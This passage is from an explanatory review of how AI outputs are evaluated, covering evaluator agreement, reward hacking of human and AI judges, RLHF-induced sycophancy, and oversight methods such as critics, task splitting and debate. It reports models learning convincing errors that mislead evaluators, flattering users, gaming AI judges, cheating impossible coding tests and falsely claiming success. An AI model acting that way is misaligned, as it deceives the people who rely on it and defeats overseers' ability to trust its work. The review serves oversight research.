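Evaluators can also disagree because they check different parts of a report. Human evaluators chose five to eight claims in each report and checked their citations, while an AI judge selected claims separately. Their verdicts on citations matched in 50% to 63% of comparisons. When both checked the same claims, agreement rose to 69% on whether the citations fully supported a claim and 75% on whether the individual citations were relevant to it.

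Hwang and colleagues then varied the evaluators' expertise. Evaluators served as near-experts when they judged reports on questions from within or near their own field, and as deep experts when they judged reports answering questions they had written themselves on topics they knew intimately, often from their own research. The AI judge's overall scores matched the near-experts' preferences 65.0% of the time and the deep experts' 57.3%. The researchers conclude that the judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert. On relevance, however, the judge's scores matched the deep experts' preferences more often (54.7%) than the near-experts' (43.3%).

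Neither difference is firm evidence. Near-experts made only 60 comparisons and deep experts made 75, so the 7.7-point difference in overall agreement is smaller than its standard error of about 8 points. The questions also differed between the two settings, as did one of the systems that wrote the reports.

In a follow-up experiment, the evaluators looked again at cases where they and the AI judge had disagreed about relevance, this time with the judge's explanation. Near-experts adopted the judge's answer more often than deep experts did, while deep experts more often decided that both answers were defensible. Both groups kept their own answer about equally often, in 15% to 17% of cases. Near-experts may have deferred because the judge was right or because they did not know enough to see what was wrong with its explanation. The experiment had no answer key, so it cannot distinguish these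 possibilities.

Experts can also write down what they look for, so that others can apply it. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, did this for the sources that AI systems cite when answering questions about the news. Experts drew up written standards, and two other experts used them to classify about 150 sources. A source counted as bad if it was commercial, informal, state-controlled or outside its area of competence. The researchers then built an AI judge that followed the standards, and compared it with judges that two AI coding agents designed from only a short description of the task and some examples.

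The researchers used Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, to measure agreement on which sources were bad. The judge with the experts' standards, which ran on Claude Code, scored 0.79 against the expert consensus. The uncalibrated judges scored 0.30 (Codex) and 0.03 (Claude Code).

The difference comes from the standards, but it does not show that the uncalibrated judges were bad at recognising unreliable sources, because nobody had told them what the experts meant by a bad source. A judge would have lost marks for accepting an accurate report from a state-controlled outlet. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth and that another panel might have set different standards. They also work for Forum AI, which builds judges of this kind. Even the calibrated judge correlated only weakly with the experts (0.37) on how well each whole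 answer was sourced.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Many of these studies measure agreement because nobody has an answer key. The NeurIPS reviewing experiment, which Leike used as evidence that evaluation works, has the same limitation. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports that the conference sent 10% of its 2021 submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on 23% of them.

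Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers at random would have agreed on 64.9% of them. The actual committees agreed on 77%, which is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, (0.77 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649) ≈ 0.34. They agreed mostly on what to reject. If the organisers had repeated the process with new committees, about half of the accepted papers would have been different.

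Disagreement sets an upper limit on accuracy. If every paper has one right decision, one of the two committees must be wrong about each disputed paper. Together they made at least 23 mistakes per 100 papers, or 11.5 each on average, so their average accuracy was at most 88.5%.

Agreement does not set a useful lower limit. In principle, both committees could have been wrong about every paper they agreed on, which would make them right only 11.5% of the time. If we assume that each committee has the same accuracy a and that their mistakes are independent, we can estimate it from

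a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77

This gives an accuracy of either 87% or 13%, and we cannot tell from agreement alone which is right. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since the committees came from the same research community and followed the same guidelines.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021) point out in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that if two committees chose papers by counting their references, their decisions would be consistent but not correct. Cortes and Lawrence ran the original version of the experiment in 2014, when two committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers. After correcting for how generous each reviewer was, they estimate that about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Reviewers may reasonably differ because they judge novelty as well as rigour.

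Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 scores with the number of citations each paper had since received. Among accepted papers, there was no significant correlation between score and citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Part of this contrast may be a statistical effect, because the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to detect.

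Citations measure influence, and an influential paper can still contain an error. Some of the disputes in 2021 were about correctness, where there is a right answer. In some cases, one committee noticed that a proof was incorrect and the other did not. If both had missed the error and accepted the paper, the organisers would have counted the result as agreement.

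## How training exploits the errors that evaluators miss

An evaluator who overlooks some errors may still be good enough to test a model, because testing does not change the model's answers. But training makes whatever the evaluator approves more common, including false positives, so an error that was rare when someone measured the evaluator's accuracy can become the model's usual output. Researchers call this push towards approved outputs optimisation pressure.

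Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right, 70% are plainly wrong and 10% are wrong but convincing. Evaluators approve 90% of the right answers, 5% of the plainly wrong ones and 90% of the convincing ones. In total they approve

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 30.5%

of answers, and 59% of those (0.18 / 0.305) are right. After training, 25% of the answers are right and the other 75% are wrong but convincing.

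| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 20% | 25% |
| Answers that evaluators approve | 30.5% | 90% |
| Approved answers that are right | 59% | 25% |
| Evaluators' verdicts that are correct | 85.5% | 30% |

The evaluators apply the same standards throughout, but they become less accurate because the model no longer makes the mistakes they can catch. A developer who looked only at the approval rate would see it almost triple, although the model is right only slightly more often.

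This outcome depends on the example's assumption that the model can learn to solve only a quarter of the questions. On the rest, evaluators approve convincing errors 90% of the time and plain errors 5% of the time, so training favours convincing errors. Evaluators approve right answers just as often as convincing errors. If training only made both more common in proportion, right answers would stay twice as common as convincing errors and end up as two thirds of the total.

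It also shows a weakness in J, which in Rad and colleagues' equations is the share of right answers approved minus the share of wrong answers approved. J starts at 0.74, which suggests that training will work well, but it falls to zero as the wrong answers become more convincing. Asking more evaluators would not help, because the error is systematic.

False positives usually do more damage than false rejections because they reward wrong answers, whereas a model can respond to false rejections by learning to write right answers in the form that evaluators accept. AI judges' errors are mostly false positives. In *OSReward* (2026), 88% of the errors that eight AI judges made on a benchmark of computer tasks were false positives. Their false positive rate rose from 20% to 37% on tasks longer than 16 steps, because the last five screenshots could not confirm that the whole task was done. In *Debate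 Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), false positives made up at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of the 20 set-ups that the researchers reviewed.

### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks, then compared people's verdicts on outputs from before and after RLHF.

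In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 native English speakers from the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had produced an output.

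The researchers used cheaper substitutes for these people during training. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

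| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a change in which questions it failed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on two-option questions, which is worse than chance.

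Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented or selectively quoted evidence was more persuasive. The programming model's code became less readable, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness does not explain these results.

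Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of the substitutes. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the substitutes. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the larger rise, rather than reinforcement learning as such.

The experiment provides little evidence about what people can judge with enough time. The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The researchers did not vary the time limits or the evaluators' skill.

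### What the critics found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the story. In their reruns, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

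Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing.

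In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers reply that shortened inputs are common in reinforcement learning software. They add that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long source. The critics object that the paper mentions neither choice.

The reading model was therefore like the invented model facing a question it cannot solve. It usually could not find the right answer, and its reward model could not check its answers, so it could gain reward only by arguing more convincingly. The human verdicts still show that such training can produce errors that fool people, but they are poor evidence that RLHF does so when the model can find the right answer.

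The programming result is more convincing. The software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if flaws like this explained most of the effect. Nine of the ten evaluators made more mistakes after training, but with so few people, this is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

### Ratings won by confidence and agreement

Earlier work had found that people reward qualities that have little to do with correctness. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then had crowdworkers look for errors. The researchers checked 300 outputs for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, when they contained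 fewer.

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality ratings. They acknowledge that better answers may also sound more confident, so the correlation alone does not show that confidence raises ratings. The comparison with their own checks is stronger evidence that it does.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. These studies used models that are now obsolete, but the problem has since appeared in a widely used product.

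In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it, because the model had begun to flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it did not isolate the effect of each change. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reported an experiment in which RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

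Newer evidence suggests that people's taste for agreement is weaker than this history implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to examine three large collections of human preferences. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which covers annotators in five countries. In all three, the two responses were most often equally agreeable.

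The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred responses that agreed less. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on who judges, what they see and what they are asked to do, so developers can reduce it by collecting feedback differently.

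Even a weak bias matters if training amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this happens. Let p be the share of answers that endorse a user's false belief before training, and β the strength of optimisation. When β is small,

change in p ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for endorsing − average reward for correcting)

If p is 20%, the reward gap is 0.5 and β is 0.5, the share of sycophantic answers rises by about 4 percentage points. If the reward favours correction, the same optimisation makes the model less sycophantic. The change is close to zero if the model almost never endorses the false belief before optimisation.

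The researchers used public reward models to score answers to many questions in which the user had stated a false belief. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The answers that agreed had a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers then sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

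### The same effect with AI judges

Researchers can track approval and accuracy more easily when an AI model does the judging. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model answer school maths problems, judge its own answers without a reference solution, and train on those judgements. Approval rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Even when three models from different families all had to approve an answer, they accepted 55% of the wrong ones.

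The model in that experiment had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. When allowed to write it out, the model started at 84% accuracy, and the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 points. Approval can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so training has few errors to make convincing when a model is nearly always right.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried 12 pairings of small models and AI judges on similar problems. The judges accepted more answers after training in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded this, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points. With one small judge, acceptance rose from 62% to 100% as accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. A stronger judge also accepted errors, including one in a problem about three children's drawings. The model correctly worked out that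 the children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

AI judges may have different blind spots from people, so these rates do not carry over to human evaluators. They do show that, on tasks with clear right answers, training can exploit the errors that a judge misses.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in alignment research by AI agents to be harder to spot than errors in human research, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. Their first reason is optimisation pressure: AI systems are trained for human approval more than human researchers ever are, so their remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. The paper argues for this on general grounds, and the experiments with human and AI judges support it, though they used short tasks rather than research.

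AI systems may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the purpose of a test to the model taking it. The paper has no data on how often reviewers miss such mistakes. It also warns that future alignment solutions may rest on arguments people cannot follow, but this is a prediction about systems that do not yet exist.

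Agents share weights, training processes and data, so their mistakes are more likely to coincide. Suppose ten papers each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is at least 20%. No one has yet measured how much shared weights correlate errors in research.

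Agents can also produce more research than people have time to review carefully. For this point, the paper cites a 2012 review of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The review doesn't cover how people check AI-written research.

The paper reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work, but not that reviewers fail to notice it. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are relatively easy to catch at present. They do not compare how often reviewers catch AI and human errors in equivalent work, which is the evidence their claim most needs. They do propose an exercise in which one team has an AI hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them.

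### What developers can do

Developers can limit optimisation by penalising drift from the starting model, stopping early or choosing among fewer answers, but this reduces the benefit along with the harm. Suppose 10% of a model's answers to an unsolvable question are convincing errors, and the reward model always scores these above obvious errors. Choosing the best of 32 answers produces a convincing error 97% of the time, while choosing the best of eight does so 57% of the time. If 10% of its answers to another question are right, and the reward model always scores these highest, choosing from eight answers instead of 32 also cuts its success on that question from 97% to 57%.

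It is also hard to know when to stop training. In one of Wang's pairings, accuracy was still slightly above its starting level of 61% after 40 steps, but had fallen to 43% after 150. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 78% to 99%, so a developer without an answer key would have seen only improvement. Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower limit, a penalty just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. This penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and they warn that training may exploit the detector's errors too.

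Collecting new feedback as the model changes can teach a reward model to stop approving new kinds of output that people would immediately reject, but it cannot correct mistakes that people keep making. In the invented example, the same evaluators would still approve 90% of the answers after training. Similarly, people who saw the ball-grasping hand from the same angle would have kept approving it. OpenAI tested its sycophantic update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. The problem became clear only in the days after release, through wider use and internal monitoring.

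Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", but the company released it because users responded positively. More careful or expert evaluators can catch errors that others miss, and this can change what training favours. Suppose evaluators approve an honest "I don't know" half the time. A model that cannot solve a question will then get more approval by bluffing if evaluators approve 90% of convincing errors, but by admitting ignorance if experts approve only 30% of them.

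Late in training, Wang's strongest AI judge still accepted about half of all wrong answers, while the others accepted 76% to 99%. Zhou found a much larger improvement when the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, which cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. People could do the same, but only on problems they can solve themselves. Bowkis and colleagues recommend choosing and training evaluators carefully and making agents point out their important decisions. They consider such measures "likely to be insufficient" because human judgement is limited, but do not test this.

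Developers don't have to rely on approval when they can check the outcome. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by about 3 points in Zhou's experiment without making the judge more lenient. In Wang's experiment, it raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points, but the smaller model showed no clear gain. If the check is thorough, a convincing wrong answer earns no reward. Wen and colleagues also used an automatic check to reward programs, but it ran only two simple tests, and the model learned to pass them with faulty programs.

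When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct choices in the reading task, accuracy rose, but the model's arguments were generally unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. In alignment research, developers cannot check the most important outcome, whether a powerful AI system is dangerous, because deploying it to find out would be unsafe.

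## Whether AI assistance lets people judge harder work

When developers cannot safely check an outcome, someone has to judge the work itself, even if it is too hard for any person to judge alone. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep such judgements reliable, usually with help from AI. Most replace one hard judgement with several easier ones. For example, someone who would never find a bug in a large program may be able to confirm it once an assistant points to the line.

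### Critics, splitting and debate

A critic is a model that looks for flaws in another model's work. If the first model has written a program, the critic names a line and an input on which that line goes wrong. The evaluator can then run the program on that input to check the critic's claim, instead of searching the whole program for flaws. Labellers in Saunders and colleagues' study had this kind of help when they looked for flaws in summaries.

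Confirming a flaw is easier than confirming that there are none. Suppose one program in five has a serious bug, an AI critic finds three quarters of these bugs, and the evaluator confirms every real bug it reports and dismisses every false alarm. About 6% of the programs she approves will still have a serious bug (0.05 / 0.85). Checking the critic's claims more carefully would not lower that figure, because the critic never reported the remaining bugs.

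Splitting divides a large task into parts that a person can judge. For example, a model can summarise a novel by summarising each short section, then summarising groups of those summaries until only one is left. A person can judge the final summary by comparing it with the summaries one level below instead of reading the book. Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise books this way in 2021. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) calls their work an early success for splitting on a realistic task. A weakness of the method is that people who judge the later summaries can't tell if an earlier one left out something important, such as a clue in chapter 3 that identifies the murderer.

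In debate, a method Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, replying to each other for several rounds before a human judge picks a winner. Each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge should hear about flaws she would have missed. This works only if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. An audience member at Leike's 2023 talk already used a similar method with physicists whose claims about quantum gravity were too hard to follow, getting two of them to argue with each other.

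### Leike's levels of tasks

In that talk, Leike sorted tasks into levels by how much help people need to judge them. People can judge level-one tasks reliably on their own, so developers can use ordinary RLHF on them to train an assistant. Level-two tasks are those that people can judge only with that assistant's help. Training on them produces a stronger assistant, which helps people judge level three, and so on. This scheme is called recursive reward modelling.

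Writing a large code base is a level-two task if people can check each reported bug themselves. But proving that a bug exists may take a complicated test, which could itself be wrong. If people need an assistant to check the test, writing the code base becomes a level-three task.

Leike would like to use this scheme for alignment research. At level two, people could accept research once an assistant could find no flaw that they could confirm. He agreed with an audience member that reaching level two would already be very useful. He also guessed that human institutions do worse at the higher levels, and gave economic policy as an example of something nobody may have a good way to evaluate.

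The main difficulty is knowing when to trust the assistant. From level three upwards, the assistant does work that people cannot judge directly, so they have to rely on how well it did on easier tasks. They also have to know which level a task belongs to, and the model may be better at this than they are. Leike worries that a model might recognise a level-four task that its evaluators are treating as level three, and learn that it can do anything there. He said he did not know how to solve this. Errors could presumably also pass from one level to the next, because an assistant trained by people who overlook a mistake may not learn to flag it.

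To test whether assistance works, researchers need hard tasks with known answers. Leike recommends planting flaws, as Saunders and colleagues did with summaries. The assistant must not be able to succeed just by noticing traces of the tampering. Ajeya Cotra proposed another design, sandwiching, in 2021. Researchers choose tasks on which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model, and researchers use the experts' answers only to grade the results.

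### The first human trials

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simple version of sandwiching in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that often made mistakes. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. The other, QuALITY, was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story.

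| | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model clearly did better than either people or the model alone, but the table covers only four people per task. The researchers left out a fifth person on each task who had scored far higher than the others without help (84% and 89%), because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which could teach them when to trust the model. Nobody could give them that feedback on a task whose answer was unknown.

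There may also be a simpler explanation for the result on exam questions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the chatbot's answer to the rest. A rough calculation supports this. If people knew 43% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest, they would score 57% alone, as they did. If they copied the model instead of guessing, and it was right on 57% of those questions too, they would score

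0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 75%

which is almost exactly what they scored with its help. This strategy requires no ability to judge the model's answers, and it stops being useful once the model knows everything that the person knows.

For the questions about stories, the same calculation gives 72%, a little below the actual 77%. With so few participants, the difference could be chance. Another plausible reason is that participants could check the evidence without having to trust the chatbot, because they asked it to quote the passage that contained the answer and then looked for the quotation in the story.

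Help from the model also made people overconfident. On the exam questions, Bowman and colleagues combined the participants' answers, weighting each by the participant's confidence in it. On 84 questions the combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested a critic on more realistic work. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors then rated critiques of the code. OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques that the contractors would rate highly.

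CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The researchers think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they did not know particular software libraries. On code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The raters came from the same pool of contractors as the reviewers, so their preferences are not an independent standard. But they had a description of the known bug, so their verdicts on whether a critique had caught it are more trustworthy.

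The critic also reported bugs that did not exist and made trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues warn that invented bugs could lead people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Longer critiques found more real problems but also contained more false ones, so the researchers built a search method that let them choose the balance between the two. When contractors started from the critic's draft, they often deleted its comments but seldom added their own. Together, they caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer invented ones, so people helped mainly by removing the critic's mistakes.

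*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early trials of debate, which had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people with limited access to a story answer questions about it. In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a story that the judge could not see. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges in the same setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. With a single adviser, however, stronger models led judges to more wrong answers.

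The successful trials show less about hard tasks than they seem to, because their judges lacked evidence rather than ability. Most of the judges could have answered the questions by reading the story. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges and also tried tasks without a hidden text. On those tasks, the judges did not consistently do better with debate than by answering directly.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

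Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, three of which the model answered correctly. People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had copied its answers.

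Half of these participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it helped on the questions the model had got wrong. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer and argued for it. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions will not work on a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

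The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were again right 75% of the time. Half also received GPT-4's list of points to research. Experts had confirmed that whenever the model's answer was wrong, at least one point on the list was likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction.

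The list did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Showing people where to look was apparently not enough. Unlike a critic, the list did not label any particular step as mistaken.

Combining people and AI has worked better in fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI system alone was right 87.7% of the time and people alone 80.6%, while the two combined reached 89.3%. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to test whether this would carry over to other tasks. More than 420 people answered questions ranging from logic puzzles and graduate-level science to transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user.

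On 952 test questions, the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time and the model's answer 68.9%. A rule that used the human answer when the model's confidence was low and people's was high reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the model alone. The study was far too small to show whether that gain was real. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a rule that always picked the right answer when the two differed could have reached about 78%. But the model's confidence was often just as high when it was wrong, and on the deception transcripts it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

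Xu and colleagues also tried to help people directly on the questions where the model was least sure, by showing them its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people improved from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions it had got wrong, they improved only from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance, and they still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

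Seeing the model's answers sometimes made people less accurate. On 15 of the 191 questions in this part of the study, both suggestions were wrong, and most people who saw them answered incorrectly, but most people working alone were right. Some of these questions were tedious, and people seem to have used the suggestion as a shortcut. On 24 other questions, most people working alone were wrong, but most who saw a correct suggestion were right. Suggestions helped most when they made an answer quicker to check, for example by giving people something specific to look for in a long text.

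The same study tested having the model split each question into about nine parts. The model answered every part, and people were asked about the roughly one in five where its confidence was low. The model then combined the answers.

| Questions | People alone | With splitting | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and combining facts (20) | 45% | 55% | 30% |
| Long stories (16) | 38% | 63% | 63% |
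| Graduate-level science (12) | 50% | 8% | 33% |
| Possible deception (17) | 53% | 0% | 82% |
| All 122, including other kinds | 35% | 30% | 38% |

These groups are very small, and the gain on factual questions is two extra correct answers. On the stories, the model sent people almost no questions, so the improvement is weak evidence about human judgement. The failures are more informative. In one transcript, an AI tutor chatted about gardening while secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model split the task into ten questions about weeds, plants and cats, none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. On some of the science questions, the model assigned high confidence to every part and sent no questions to people, but its final answer was wrong.

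Newer trials of debate are more encouraging. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half began with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three short turns each. The debaters' advantage over the judges was greater knowledge rather than access to a hidden text, so this trial is more like the real problem than the ones with stories.

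People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, who argued for the true claim in half of the sessions, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The evidence that debate works better is weaker than these changes suggest, because the debate group started lower. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, for which the 9-point gap between the final scores is only about 1.2 standard errors.

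Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy after a debate to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate added nothing. AI judges were less dependable than people in this trial. Debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found debate more helpful than a single adviser for judging claims about COVID-19. When the adviser argued against what people already believed, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. People who had started with mainstream scientific views had the largest drop, from 65.5% to 52.6%.

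Style can still sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), when one side used tricks such as jargon or extra length, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers told the models to use these tricks, but models trained to win human verdicts might well discover them on their own.

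### When the parts are still hard to judge

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that splitting and debate will work for the alignment research that matters most. Their first objection is that some parts of a split task remain fuzzy. For example, to decide whether a new model is safe, someone may have to judge how relevant an experiment on a different, smaller model is. Experts can disagree about that, and making it a separate question does not make the answer clearer. If they get it wrong, every conclusion that depends on the experiment may be wrong too.

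They also reply that splitting a task can be useful without making every part easy, as long as people can judge each part more reliably than they could judge the whole. They say it is an open question whether this is true of alignment research.

When an assistant splits an argument into parts, each part may have to be much easier to judge than the whole, because the evaluator has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose she would judge a whole argument correctly 60% of the time, and the assistant splits it into ten parts, all of which she must judge correctly to reach the right verdict. If her mistakes are independent, she must judge each part correctly about 95% of the time to do as well as before (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). At 90% per part, she would reach the right verdict only 35% of the time. Real arguments often don't require this much accuracy, since one misjudged part need not change the verdict.

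The other objection is that the parts can be hard to put back together. In a deductive argument this is simple, because the conclusion follows if every step is sound. But a safety assessment combines many uncertain pieces of evidence, and their errors may be correlated. Suppose a model has an even chance of being dangerous, and it passes four tests. A safe model always passes each test, while a dangerous one passes each a third of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 1% (1/82). If a dangerous model that passes one test always passes the others as well, perhaps because it can recognise tests, the chance is still 25%. An evaluator who wrongly assumed the tests were independent could judge each one perfectly and still underestimate the chance of danger by a factor of about 20.

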